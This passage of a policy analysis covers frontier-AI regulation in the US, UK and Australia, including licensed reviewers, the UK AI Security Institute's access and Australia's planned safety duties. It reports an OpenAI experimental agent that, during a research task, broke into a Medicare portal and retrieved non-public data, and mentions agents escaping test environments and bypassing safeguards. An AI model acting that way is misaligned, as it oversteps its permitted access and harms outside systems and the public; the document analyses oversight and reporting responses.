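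The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it does not show how much re-checks would achieve alone. There are also good reasons not to copy the package exactly. A second team can measure a chimney's emissions again, but two competent reviewers may honestly disagree about whether a safety framework is adequate. With only two or three IVOs, random assignment would add little uncertainty about who reviews a company, and a new reviewer would need months to learn the company's systems.

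Like a chimney reading, however, much of an assessment consists of facts that a second reviewer can check, such as whether a test took place before release, whether a log is complete, and whether a monitor ran all month. Congress could have the Under Secretary assign IVOs for terms of several years, pay them from a levy on developers, and repeat part of each assessment at random. In the example above, re-checks that raised the chance of losing the licence from 5 to 20 percent would make honesty the cheaper choice.

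Companies are already choosing reviewers without such rules. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House task force has given developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors, which sets a deadline for the September audit pledge. If Congress later passes a licensing law, some applicants will probably be firms that these developers have paid for a year or more, and the Under Secretary will have to decide whether those firms are still independent.

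### Whether the government should do the examining

Most of the public responses to the July bill accepted private reviewers. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the bill the most promising proposal to date for governing frontier AI risks. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, he likes that it licenses reviewers to judge each company's framework and keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI praised the bill's strong auditing provisions and narrower preemption. AVERI and Fathom both promote outside verification, so they could be expected to welcome a bill that makes it compulsory.

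The technology industry had objected to the June draft. Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice warned in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that its "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets and private records at risk. The July bill addresses part of this objection by letting developers impose security rules on reviewers and redact what they publish. Some risk remains, because an IVO that works for several rival laboratories would hold secrets from all of them.

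Anthropic circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic had earlier supported state regulation, but its support evidently has limits when a federal law might restrict what it can release.

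Americans for Responsible Innovation, the campaign group that had criticised SB 53, thought the July bill was better than the June draft but opposed its preemption clause. The group's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also objected that whistleblowers would have no way to report a violation. The June draft had included whistleblower protections. Removing them also weakens the reviews, because an IVO can ask for a log only if it has reason to suspect that the log exists.

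In its own framework, the group goes further, arguing that government must examine developers itself and that developers should report to it every quarter how far they have automated AI research. A public examiner does not depend on the developer for future contracts and can use classified intelligence about attackers. If agents began doing most of the work of building the next model, the quarterly reports would show officials the change as it happened. The bill's quarterly summaries cover catastrophic risk from internal use, but a developer that judged that risk low could leave out how much of its research agents were doing.

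The small number of companies strengthens the case for public examiners. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on another plan that relied on private assessors, suggested that with roughly five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment "could be faster and more independent" than a private industry built from scratch. The usual argument for co-regulation, that industry can supply more inspectors than government, is much weaker for five companies than for thousands of stockbrokers.

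Supporters of IVOs can reply, as supporters of a FINRA-style body do, that government lacks the staff. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* describes CAISI as sidelined and short of resources and talent. Public inspection is not always effective either. In a second Gujarat experiment on the same group of plants, the regulator made many more inspections, but average pollution hardly fell, partly because the regulator was already targeting its own visits at the worst offenders. Extra examiners may achieve little if nobody chooses their targets well or acts on what they find.

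A shortage of government experts also undermines the licensing of private reviewers, because the Under Secretary would have to judge each applicant's methods, notice when those methods became obsolete and recognise lenient reports. The June draft authorised $100 million a year for three years and let CAISI pay technical staff above the normal federal scale. The July bill assigned nearly all of the work to the new Under Secretary and included neither provision.

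## The United Kingdom's move from voluntary testing to legal powers

The UK government already employs the kind of experts that the US government lacks, but they have no legal power over developers. The AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested frontier models since 2023 with the developers' consent. In October 2026 ministers proposed a law that could make some testing compulsory, and a month later a committee of MPs argued that the UK's rules had ten serious gaps.

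### Testing by agreement

The Institute opened in November 2023. That month, at an international AI summit at Bletchley Park, developers agreed to give it access to models before release. It has over 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament by the AI minister. The EU's AI Office, which has much stronger powers, had about 40 people working on AI safety in June.

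A participating developer gives the Institute access to a new model before launch. Testers examine what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold. They might check whether it can break into a practice network on its own, and then whether an unskilled user could get it to do so. The developer can use the results to fix the model before release. In October the Institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

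*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits these tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that outside testing is useful, although the number alone does not show how serious the flaws were or whether the developers fixed them. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators also use Inspect, the Institute's open-source evaluation software.

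No law requires developers to take part. The Institute cannot demand a model if a developer declines to share it, or postpone a launch if the developer hands the model over only two days beforehand. If the Institute's scientists concluded that a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons were too weak, and the company disagreed, the company could still release the model.

Developers have declined testing before. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that in 2024 the House of Commons science committee found the Institute had been unable to test some models before release. The committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access, contrary to the agreement at Bletchley Park. Such public criticism was about the strongest response available.

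### The interruption of September 2026

The next failure came from outside the companies. In late September, Politico reported that the White House had asked frontier developers to withhold new models from the Institute until US agencies had finished their reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access resumed after 17 days. Narayan told Parliament that officials had worked with the developers and the US government to keep the Institute's access.

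Even a short wait can leave the Institute too little time to test a model properly before launch. Suppose a developer plans to launch a model in 30 days and gives it to American officials first. If they take 20 days, the Institute has ten left, less than half the EU code's usual minimum for an evaluation. The Institute could keep testing after the launch, but attackers would also have access to the model by then.

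The American framework for reviewing models before release could also interrupt the Institute's access, which therefore depends on the goodwill of the US government as well as the developers. The framework is still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as an unknown whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### From reluctance to the October measures

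Pressure for legislation had been growing since the start of September. Members of the House of Lords asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026). A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new safety law and an oversight body "with teeth" that would cover the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). News then emerged that agents built by American developers had hacked or tried to hack government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada.

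Ministers were hesitant at first. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business and science committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". At the Labour Party conference soon afterwards, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

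In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) put this claim to John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, who said Narayan was overstating the law. Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but it is unlikely to be a crime, and the owners of the material generally have to sue to enforce their rights. Copyright also does not stop a company from training a model in California and selling it in Britain. When the picture agency Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

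On 12 October the government announced a set of measures:

- It would extend a programme that uses frontier AI to find weaknesses in government software. Two pilots had found and dealt with 1,352 vulnerabilities at 18 departments.
- The Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre would help plan how government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm.
- The government would explore how British expertise in computer hardware could help outsiders verify what developers say about their systems.
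- It would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before the House of Lords, to deal with AI-assisted hacking and loss of control.

Only the bill could place legal duties on companies. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." He had no power to stop a release if the developer disagreed with him about whether its controls were adequate.

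The most useful new idea was to have organisations report near misses. If an AI agent at a water company tried to switch off an alarm and an engineer stopped it in time, most of the American rules on incidents would not require a report, because nobody was harmed, but other water companies would want to know. The government said it would work out the details with the operators who would have to carry out the measures, which suggests that hospitals, utilities and similar bodies would do much of the reporting. A scheme that left out developers would miss the best source of information, because a developer may be able to see the same fault among hundreds of customers, while an operator sees only its own systems.

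### The new clause in the cyber bill

The bill mainly aims to protect essential services such as health care, energy and drinking water from cyberattack. The government tabled its AI amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as understanding how AI security incidents happen and preventing them from happening again.

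Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a much wider power. By her account, the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require developers to test their own models. Ministers could impose sanctions on companies that did not comply.

The bill would apply to AI developers through their customers. Smith argues that if an energy company or a data centre used an AI model, both the model and its developer could count as critical suppliers. A product built on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, could also count, so a developer might face British duties because of a customer it did not know about.

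The British duties are tied to essential services, whereas the laws in Europe and the United States pick out developers by the computing power they use and, in some cases, their revenue. The British approach puts the duties where a failure would do most damage to the public, but it is poorly suited to some of the main risks. An agent that escaped from a developer's test environment might have no British customers. Even if its developer supplied a hospital with another model, a court might have to decide whether the government could inspect the one that escaped.

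Much depends on details that ministers plan to set out in secondary legislation after consulting industry. The consultation would give developers a chance to object to unworkable tests. The government has also proposed restricting international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which would matter to a company whose test results described a working method of attack.

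Smith thinks these powers received far too little scrutiny. The government introduced the clause at the last stage that allowed substantial amendments, and she expected one day of debate, on 26 October, to be the only real chance to examine it. Her complaint is strong because Parliament can normally accept or reject secondary legislation but not amend it, so members would not have the same opportunity to narrow the power when later rules came before them.

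In mid-November the Lords' National Resilience Committee said the bill fell short of the security standards the country needed and urged ministers to widen it and give regulators enough resources. *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reported that a major vote on the bill was due eight days later, on 24 November. Even once the bill becomes law, developers will not know what the clause requires of them until ministers have written the detailed rules.

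### The ten gaps in *Guardrails for growth*

Byrne's committee opened its inquiry on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described the safety concerns that had led them to leave, and MPs then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the committee's announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The Institute and senior officials appeared last.

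The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) followed on 18 November. It praises the Institute's work as "invaluable" but finds that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Most of its ten gaps have at least a partial answer in one of the American laws or proposals:

| Gap in the UK's framework | A law or proposal elsewhere that addresses it |
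|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm and risk | The FRONTIER Act would weigh a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk |
| No legal power to obtain access to models | The FRONTIER Act would give licensed reviewers access to the largest developers' records and systems |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028 |
| Too little control over internal deployment, training and containment | The SAFE AI Act would have officials test models before internal use |
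| No safety evidence required before release | Hassabis's standards body would eventually make models pass tests first |
| No compulsory incident reporting | New York will require reports within 72 hours |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | The FRONTIER Act would allow emergency orders |
| Too few safeguards for irreversible release | Hassabis's tests could cover open models |
| Inadequate liability and redress | The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions |
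| Too little protection for whistleblowers | California protects employees who work on critical risks |

The September interruption is the clearest evidence for a legal power to obtain access. The committee points out that cooperation also does not guarantee that developers will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the Institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. It cites agents that had broken out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. A developer in Britain that discovered such an escape would have no specific duty to tell the Institute.

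Soon afterwards, Byrne told the Prime Minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. There may have been good security reasons for the redactions, but readers of the published version cannot judge those reasons. An official with a right to see the full text could, which supports the case for independent verification.

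The concern about irreversible release arises from open-weight models. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. The committee notes that Chinese developers are releasing more open-weight models, and that the models' low cost will probably speed adoption. A power to halt deployment would do little once the weights were public. Any check would have to happen before release, and it could be hard to enforce if the developer had no office or assets in Britain.

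The committee also proposes a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Unlike California's law, this would let a court find that a company's own framework permitted too much risk. Britain has regulated workplaces in a similar way since 1974. Employers must protect their workers so far as is reasonably practicable, but they decide much of how to do it, and inspectors can stop dangerous work immediately. This approach is harder to apply to AI because experts agree much less about which precautions are reasonable.

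MPs present this as a way to get more from AI. In their report, they cite OECD estimates that AI could raise annual growth in British labour productivity by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points, and argue that people will not adopt systems they do not trust. That is plausible for hospitals and banks, but less certain for customers in general, since many already use AI without waiting for a law.

### Why the regulator might be separate from the Institute

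The committee stresses that the Institute is not a regulator, and says that government, which is accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. There are good reasons to give the power to demand models and block releases to a body other than the Institute, although giving it to the Institute would be the simplest reform.

A developer's engineers may tell a scientific adviser about a result they do not yet understand. If that adviser could fine the company or stop its launch, lawyers would probably check every answer first. If the Institute also regulated developers, it would have a conflict of interest when judging safeguards it had helped design. Scientists who want to research new kinds of risk may also not want to spend their time preparing court cases.

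A separate regulator would still need technical advice, though, and Britain has a limited number of people who can give it. The regulator could order tests and have the Institute carry them out. Developers would then ask what the Institute tells the regulator. The separation would achieve little if the Institute shared everything, but if it shared nothing, the regulator might approve a model that government scientists knew to be dangerous. Parliament could require the Institute to report only findings above a defined level of danger and keep the rest confidential.

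Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a larger role for private evaluators. The Institute would help set requirements for firms that assess AI used in critical infrastructure, and Britain's national accreditation service would certify the firms that met them. The proposal resembles the FRONTIER Act's system of licensed reviewers, but it would rely on government purchasing instead of a duty on developers. Certified firms could take over some of the Institute's routine testing. However, they too would need access to the models, and certification alone would not oblige developers to grant it.

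### The Prime Minister's four principles

The government's fullest public response so far came on 30 November, when the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, appeared before a committee of MPs that included Byrne. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham quoted a letter he had just received from the Institute. Its scientists had found evidence that developers' use of AI to build their next models was speeding up development. They believed, though with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

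Burnham then set out four principles. Humans must be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents rapidly. Independent experts, perhaps working inside the laboratories, must be able to check whether companies manage risks effectively. Governments should pursue AI's benefits while reducing its dangers.

Byrne said the principles echoed much of his committee's report, and they do on incident reports and verification. But Burnham presented them as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails", which Britain would continue during its G20 presidency in 2027. An international agreement could cover developers that British law cannot reach, but it may take years to negotiate, and Britain could introduce a domestic duty to report incidents without waiting for one. By convention, governments reply to committee reports within two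 months, so a formal answer on each of the ten gaps would be due in January.

### The Dumfries House Principles

Developers made their own promises four days later. In September, King Charles had invited leading figures in AI to Dumfries House in Scotland to consider whether they could agree on a set of principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts discussions on transatlantic relations, then ran further confidential talks and announced the result at Buckingham Palace on 4 December in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026).

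LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the signatories. The ten principles commit them to models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and remain under human control. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that the principles also call for companies to share AI's benefits fairly, protect the environment and leave humans responsible for the most consequential decisions.

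The principles are voluntary and carry no penalties, according to Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), and the Ditchley Foundation says they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. Anyone who wants to check compliance therefore has to rely on what the companies disclose. The wording makes checking harder because people could argue for years about whether a model is honest "by design". It is easier to establish whether a company hired an auditor, as the White House accord requires.

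Thesis9 suggests that others could quote the principles back at the companies later. This would be of some use in Parliament, where an MP could ask a signatory how withholding a model from the Institute fits its promise of transparency. As with the White House accord, a promise would carry more weight if a company repeated it in a contract or an advertisement.

### Whether compulsion would cost Britain its early access

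Developers can make a good case for keeping testing voluntary. The Institute became influential without the power to compel cooperation, and companies give it models partly because it offers expert help. A statute could require companies to hand over models and documents, but it could hardly make engineers volunteer their doubts. A company that resented the law might meet the deadline with the least helpful submission allowed, and Britain might then learn less than it does now, despite its stronger legal powers.

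MPs can reply that cooperation depends on what testing costs the company. A developer that weighs only money shares a model voluntarily when

*A* > *q* × *D*

where *A* is the value to it of the Institute's advice and approval, *q* is the chance that the tests reveal something that leads it to postpone the launch, and *D* is the cost of postponing. Suppose the advice is worth $5 million, the chance of a serious finding is 10 percent and a delay would cost $20 million. The expected cost is $2 million, so the developer cooperates. If a rival is about to launch and a delay would cost $100 million, the expected cost rises to $10 million and the developer declines. It also rises to $10 million if the delay would still cost $20 million but the company's own staff think there is an even chance of a serious flaw.

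Companies are therefore least willing to volunteer for outside tests when they are in a race or suspect that something is wrong, which is when the tests are most useful. A careful company would still want to find the flaw, since an accident could harm it far more than a delay would. The law is for companies that are less careful or that think they can manage the problem alone.

Legal powers need not end cooperation between regulators and developers. In Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, regulators with such powers still settle most cases by persuasion. There is a little evidence for this from Europe, where Mätzler found the AI Office's supervision very cooperative in the year before its powers took effect, when developers knew the powers were coming. Some developers may welcome a law. Burnham told MPs that people at the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, had said that intervention was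 needed. But a company can support guardrails in general and oppose a particular guardrail, as Anthropic's draft bill in Washington showed.

Smith argues that Britain's bargaining power is limited because it has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models, including for defence against hackers. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK and 11 percent in the EU. If new powers made Britain a more difficult market for developers, she warns, British hospitals and companies might have to find and fix security weaknesses using older models than their attackers have.

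Those figures only partly support her worry. Developers held back some releases even though Britain had no frontier AI law, so other rules or commercial reasons must explain at least some of the delays. The gap between Britain and the EU is also small, given how much stricter the EU's rules are. Britain also has some influence because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Still, a developer could easily decide that a small market was not worth accepting an open-ended inspection power, which is a reason to write narrow triggers and short deadlines into the law.

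Legal powers would be least useful in another dispute with Washington. A statutory duty to share a model with the Institute would give a developer a good reason to refuse an informal request from the White House, but the American government could replace the request with an export control order, as it did with Anthropic's models in the summer. The developer would then have to break one country's law or keep the model out of Britain, and most would probably keep it out. To secure early access, Britain would need an agreement with the United States as well as its own law.

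## Australia's planned duties and regulator

Australia, like Britain, has no large frontier developer of its own and no law written for foreign ones. On 10 November 2026, its government promised such a law, which would impose six duties on frontier developers and create a new regulator to enforce them. Ministers had been planning AI legislation since July, but they proposed the safety duties because an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal.

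### The Medicare portal incident

Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, publishes spending statistics through an online portal. In June 2026 OpenAI gave an experimental agent a research task that required figures on government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The agent was for internal training and evaluation, and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

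Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to make the Medicare portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files, created a small test file and retrieved both public and non-public data.

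OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, deleted anything or kept its access. The damage was therefore slight, but the agent had attacked a government server during an ordinary research task, and OpenAI took weeks to notice.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs | 54 |
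| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and tells the national cyber security centre | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber coordinator know | 92 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dates the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in California when it happened. AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives 18 July, but the tabled documents contradict this. Albanese complained that OpenAI took too long to reveal the incident, and his deputy, Richard Marles, called the delay and the intrusion "completely unacceptable".

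A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If OpenAI had had to report within 72 hours of recording the incident, the email would have arrived by 15 August, almost four weeks sooner but still eight weeks after the breach. To find the intrusion earlier, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents' runs in real time. California's reporting duty would probably not have applied, since nobody was hurt.

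The government caused some of the delay. OpenAI wrote at 2:42 a.m. on a Thursday to a mailbox meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed the message until Friday afternoon. A compulsory report will be of little use unless it goes to an office staffed around the clock.

### What the rapid review recommended

The government commissioned a review in September, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published it on 10 November. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls OpenAI's cooperation after the disclosure constructive, but the timing and method of the disclosure inadequate. Officials had good procedures for malicious hacking, but these were not designed for an agent that broke in without a hostile human behind it. Officials were unsure whether this was a new kind of incident, so they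 were slow to consider what it meant for policy.

Several of the review's 18 recommendations concern developers. The government should exchange information and staff with them, and consider compulsory reporting of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents" within set periods. It should also encourage developers to do research, training and safety work in Australia, to "maximise leverage" over them. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) adds that agencies are to examine new criminal measures, and the AI Safety Institute is to consider what capacity it needs for research and testing.

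Misaligned behaviour is conduct that the developer did not intend, such as a model lying to its testers. It can occur without any break-in. Reports of such behaviour could give early warning of more serious failures, but the reporting duty would need a threshold. If one run in a million showed some misalignment, a developer that reviewed a billion runs would have a thousand incidents to report.

Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations, but under several of them the government need only "consider" or "explore" something. As EconoTimes points out, the review itself created no reporting duty and set no start date. Albanese made a firmer promise in the plan he announced the same day.

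### The six duties and what is still undecided

The plan would apply to frontier AI companies that operate in Australia or want to. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* sets out the duties. Each leaves Parliament or the regulator a good deal to decide:

| A company would have to | Questions for the legislation |
|---|---|
| Maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment | Would the duty cover a test environment in another country? |
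| Identify and manage serious risks from its models | Who decides how much risk is acceptable? |
| Allow independent evaluation | Who chooses and pays the evaluator, and must the evaluation come before release? |
| Notify the government rapidly of incidents | What counts as an incident, and how many hours or days does the company have? |
| Publish its safety and security frameworks | Can the state punish a company for breaking its own framework? |
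| Adapt as the standards change | How much notice does the company get? |

The first duty could matter most for internal deployment. The agent in the Medicare incident was not on sale, so a duty that started at release would not have covered it. If "every stage of development" means what it appears to mean, OpenAI would have had to secure the agent's test environment too.

According to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, a new regulator would monitor compliance and could impose "significant" penalties. The AI Safety Institute would help it with technical oversight. The Institute has some experience, since the Attorney-General's Department listed testing frontier systems among the Institute's work in July.

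EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that the government defines frontier AI companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models. That definition clearly covers OpenAI, but it is less clear whether it covers a company whose best model is a year behind. A statute will need a measurable threshold, or a regulator with the power to designate companies by name.

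The government has decided to have a statute, a regulator, compulsory incident reports and some form of independent evaluation. It has not decided the amount of the penalties, the reporting deadline or the thresholds. In July it expected to introduce its AI legislation in early 2027, but in November it had set no date for the bill.

### The criminal offence under consideration

The government has also said that it may introduce criminal penalties for serious breaches of the safety standards. The other option is a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it.

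Australian law has had an offence of this type for foreign bribery since 2024. If an employee or agent of a company bribes a foreign official for the company's benefit, the company is guilty unless it can show it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone in senior management knew about the bribe.

This approach is harder to apply to AI than to bribery. Bribery is already a crime when a person does it, so prosecutors have a clear act to prove before they turn to the company. An AI agent cannot commit a crime in the usual sense, because the law has no way to attribute an intention to it. Parliament would therefore have to define the harmful conduct, perhaps as an act that would be an offence if a person had done it intentionally. Courts would then have to decide what steps were reasonable when experts still disagree about how to contain agents.

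Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, thinks the Medicare incident exposed a gap in criminal liability. He does not want anyone to escape blame by arguing that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Michael Duffy, a legal academic at Monash University, welcomed the government's interest but expects it will be hard to prove fault and to show that a harm was foreseeable. Ed Santow of the University of Technology Sydney thinks civil penalties would be "much more useful". He compared the subject to workplace safety, where unreasonable conduct brings a civil penalty and reckless disregard for safety can bring criminal charges.

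Santow's version fits the Medicare incident better. On the known facts, OpenAI was slow to find and report the intrusion. A regulator could punish that with a civil penalty without proving recklessness. A criminal charge would be more appropriate if a company had repeatedly seen its agents break into outside systems and kept running them without new controls.

### From voluntary guidance to AI standards

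The duties reverse a policy that was less than a year old. In 2024 the government had proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, but its National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped them and relied mainly on existing law. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* lists the voluntary documents Australia had depended on since 2019. It also notes that the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had recommended against mandatory guardrails in August 2025 because it feared they would discourage innovation. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, said that the new legislation would "build on" the National AI Plan, which overstates the continuity between the two.

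Albanese announced the change of course on 15 July 2026, two months before OpenAI's email. According to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*, he set up an Office of AI in his own department to draft national AI standards. He also warned against "subcontracting our national sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies".

A consultation followed in September. PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026) focuses on large data centres and on AI training in Australia. Data centres would have to contribute to the energy transition, limit their water use and impose no net costs on consumers. Companies that train models would have to invest in local skills and research, and support people in the creative and media sectors. In return, the paper promises one consistent national approach and quicker approvals.

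The November safety duties will form part of the same AI standards as the September proposals. Those proposals mainly set terms for companies that want to build or train in Australia, whereas the safety duties would also bind companies that only sell there. Putting both in one law could help the regulator, because a developer that wanted approval for a data centre would have a reason to keep a good safety record. It could also weaken the regulator if ministers worried that a large penalty would deter investment.

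### Industry codes under the Online Safety Act

In July Albanese called AI "a bigger challenge and a bigger opportunity than social media" (Matulionyte 2026, *Australia wants to ‘manage’ AI. What will that look like?*). Australia has already co-regulated social media and other online services for several years under the Online Safety Act of 2021.

The Act divides the online industry into eight sections, including social media, search engines and app stores. The eSafety Commissioner, an independent regulator, can ask trade associations to draft a code for each section. She registers a code if she is satisfied that it gives the community appropriate safeguards. Otherwise, she can refuse it and write a binding industry standard herself, which either house of parliament can disallow.

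The sanctions differ too. A company that breaches a registered code first receives a direction to comply, and can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million if it ignores the direction. A company that breaches a standard risks that penalty straight away. Trade associations therefore have an incentive to draft an acceptable code, because they keep control of the wording and their members get a warning before a penalty.

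In April 2022 the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, asked for codes on the most harmful material, including child sexual abuse and terrorist content. The associations submitted eight. In June 2023 she accepted five and refused two, one covering messaging, email, dating and gaming services and the other covering websites, apps and file storage. She objected mainly that the drafts did not commit email and storage services strongly enough to look for known child abuse images, which software can recognise by comparing files with a database.

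She delayed her decision on the eighth code, for search engines, because the draft did not cover generative AI, which Google and Microsoft had since announced they would build into their search engines. The associations revised the code to cover AI-generated material, and she registered it that September.

She wrote standards to replace the two codes she had refused, and they took effect in December 2024. Apple, the messaging service Signal and digital rights groups feared that the duty to detect illegal material in her drafts would force companies to scan private messages or weaken encryption. The final standards made clear that no company had to break or weaken end-to-end encryption. They also cover some generative AI services and the platforms that distribute models, so part of the AI industry already works under a standard that a regulator wrote after refusing industry's own draft.

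When the Commissioner sought a second set of codes, on children's access to pornography and other unsuitable material, she again pressed the associations for stronger commitments, including on AI chatbots. She registered all nine codes in 2025. The associations knew by then that she would write the rules herself if she had to, which probably made them more willing to compromise. This fits the second pyramid in Ayres and Braithwaite's theory, in which industry gets the first attempt and government takes over if the result is too weak.

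The weakness of the process was that it was slow. The two standards took effect 32 months after the Commissioner first asked for codes, and frontier developers release several generations of models in that time. The search engine code is more encouraging, because the associations fixed it in about three months once they knew what the regulator wanted.

### Whether industry will draft any of the AI standards

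It is unclear from the government's announcements whether industry will have a comparable role under the AI plan. The Office of AI is drafting the standards from the start, rather than only after a code has failed. Each company would write its own safety framework, which is a form of co-regulation but differs from drafting a rule that also binds the company's competitors.

Companies can still influence the standards through consultations and parliament, which appointed a joint select committee on AI in August, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The regulator might also let them draft technical details later, such as the format of incident reports or how evaluators get access to a model. Their drafting would help there because developers know how their systems store logs and control access.

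The case for a code is weaker for deciding how much risk is acceptable. The eSafety Commissioner could tell that the drafts she refused were too weak because she knew what other companies already did to detect abuse images. A new AI regulator would have few such comparisons, and the developers drafting the code would understand the subject better than the officials judging it. If Parliament did copy the Online Safety Act, it would be wise to set a short deadline for the draft and let the regulator impose a temporary standard in the meantime.

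### Responses to the plan

Some researchers and campaigners wanted a law well before the breach. Ahead of the 2025 election, an open letter from Australians for AI Safety asked the next government to create a safety institute and pass an AI act with mandatory guardrails. The Institute now exists, and the November plan would introduce much of what the letter wanted from an act for frontier developers, but not for the many companies that use AI in hiring, lending or medicine.

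Those companies would fall under other reforms. In July ministers had listed AI safety priorities that included a digital duty of care, workplace safety, privacy, and consumer risks from AI agents. Henry Fraser, a legal academic at the Queensland University of Technology, welcomed the renewed energy.

Angela Colantuono of the software company SAP welcomed the announcement but said the debate about frontier models had "consumed most of the oxygen". She expected the framework to have its greatest practical effect on the AI already running inside businesses and government agencies. That is doubtful for the six duties, because they apply to developers of the most advanced models. They would affect an Australian bank mainly through its AI supplier, for example if an evaluation delayed a new model.

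In its public response to the incident, OpenAI said that the model had taken actions the company had not authorised, and offered to brief Services Australia's security staff and hand over evidence. The rapid review recommends that officials work with the Australian taskforce OpenAI has set up. The government accepts that it needs this cooperation, but Burke wants to make reporting compulsory so that it happens "immediately" when AI "goes rogue".

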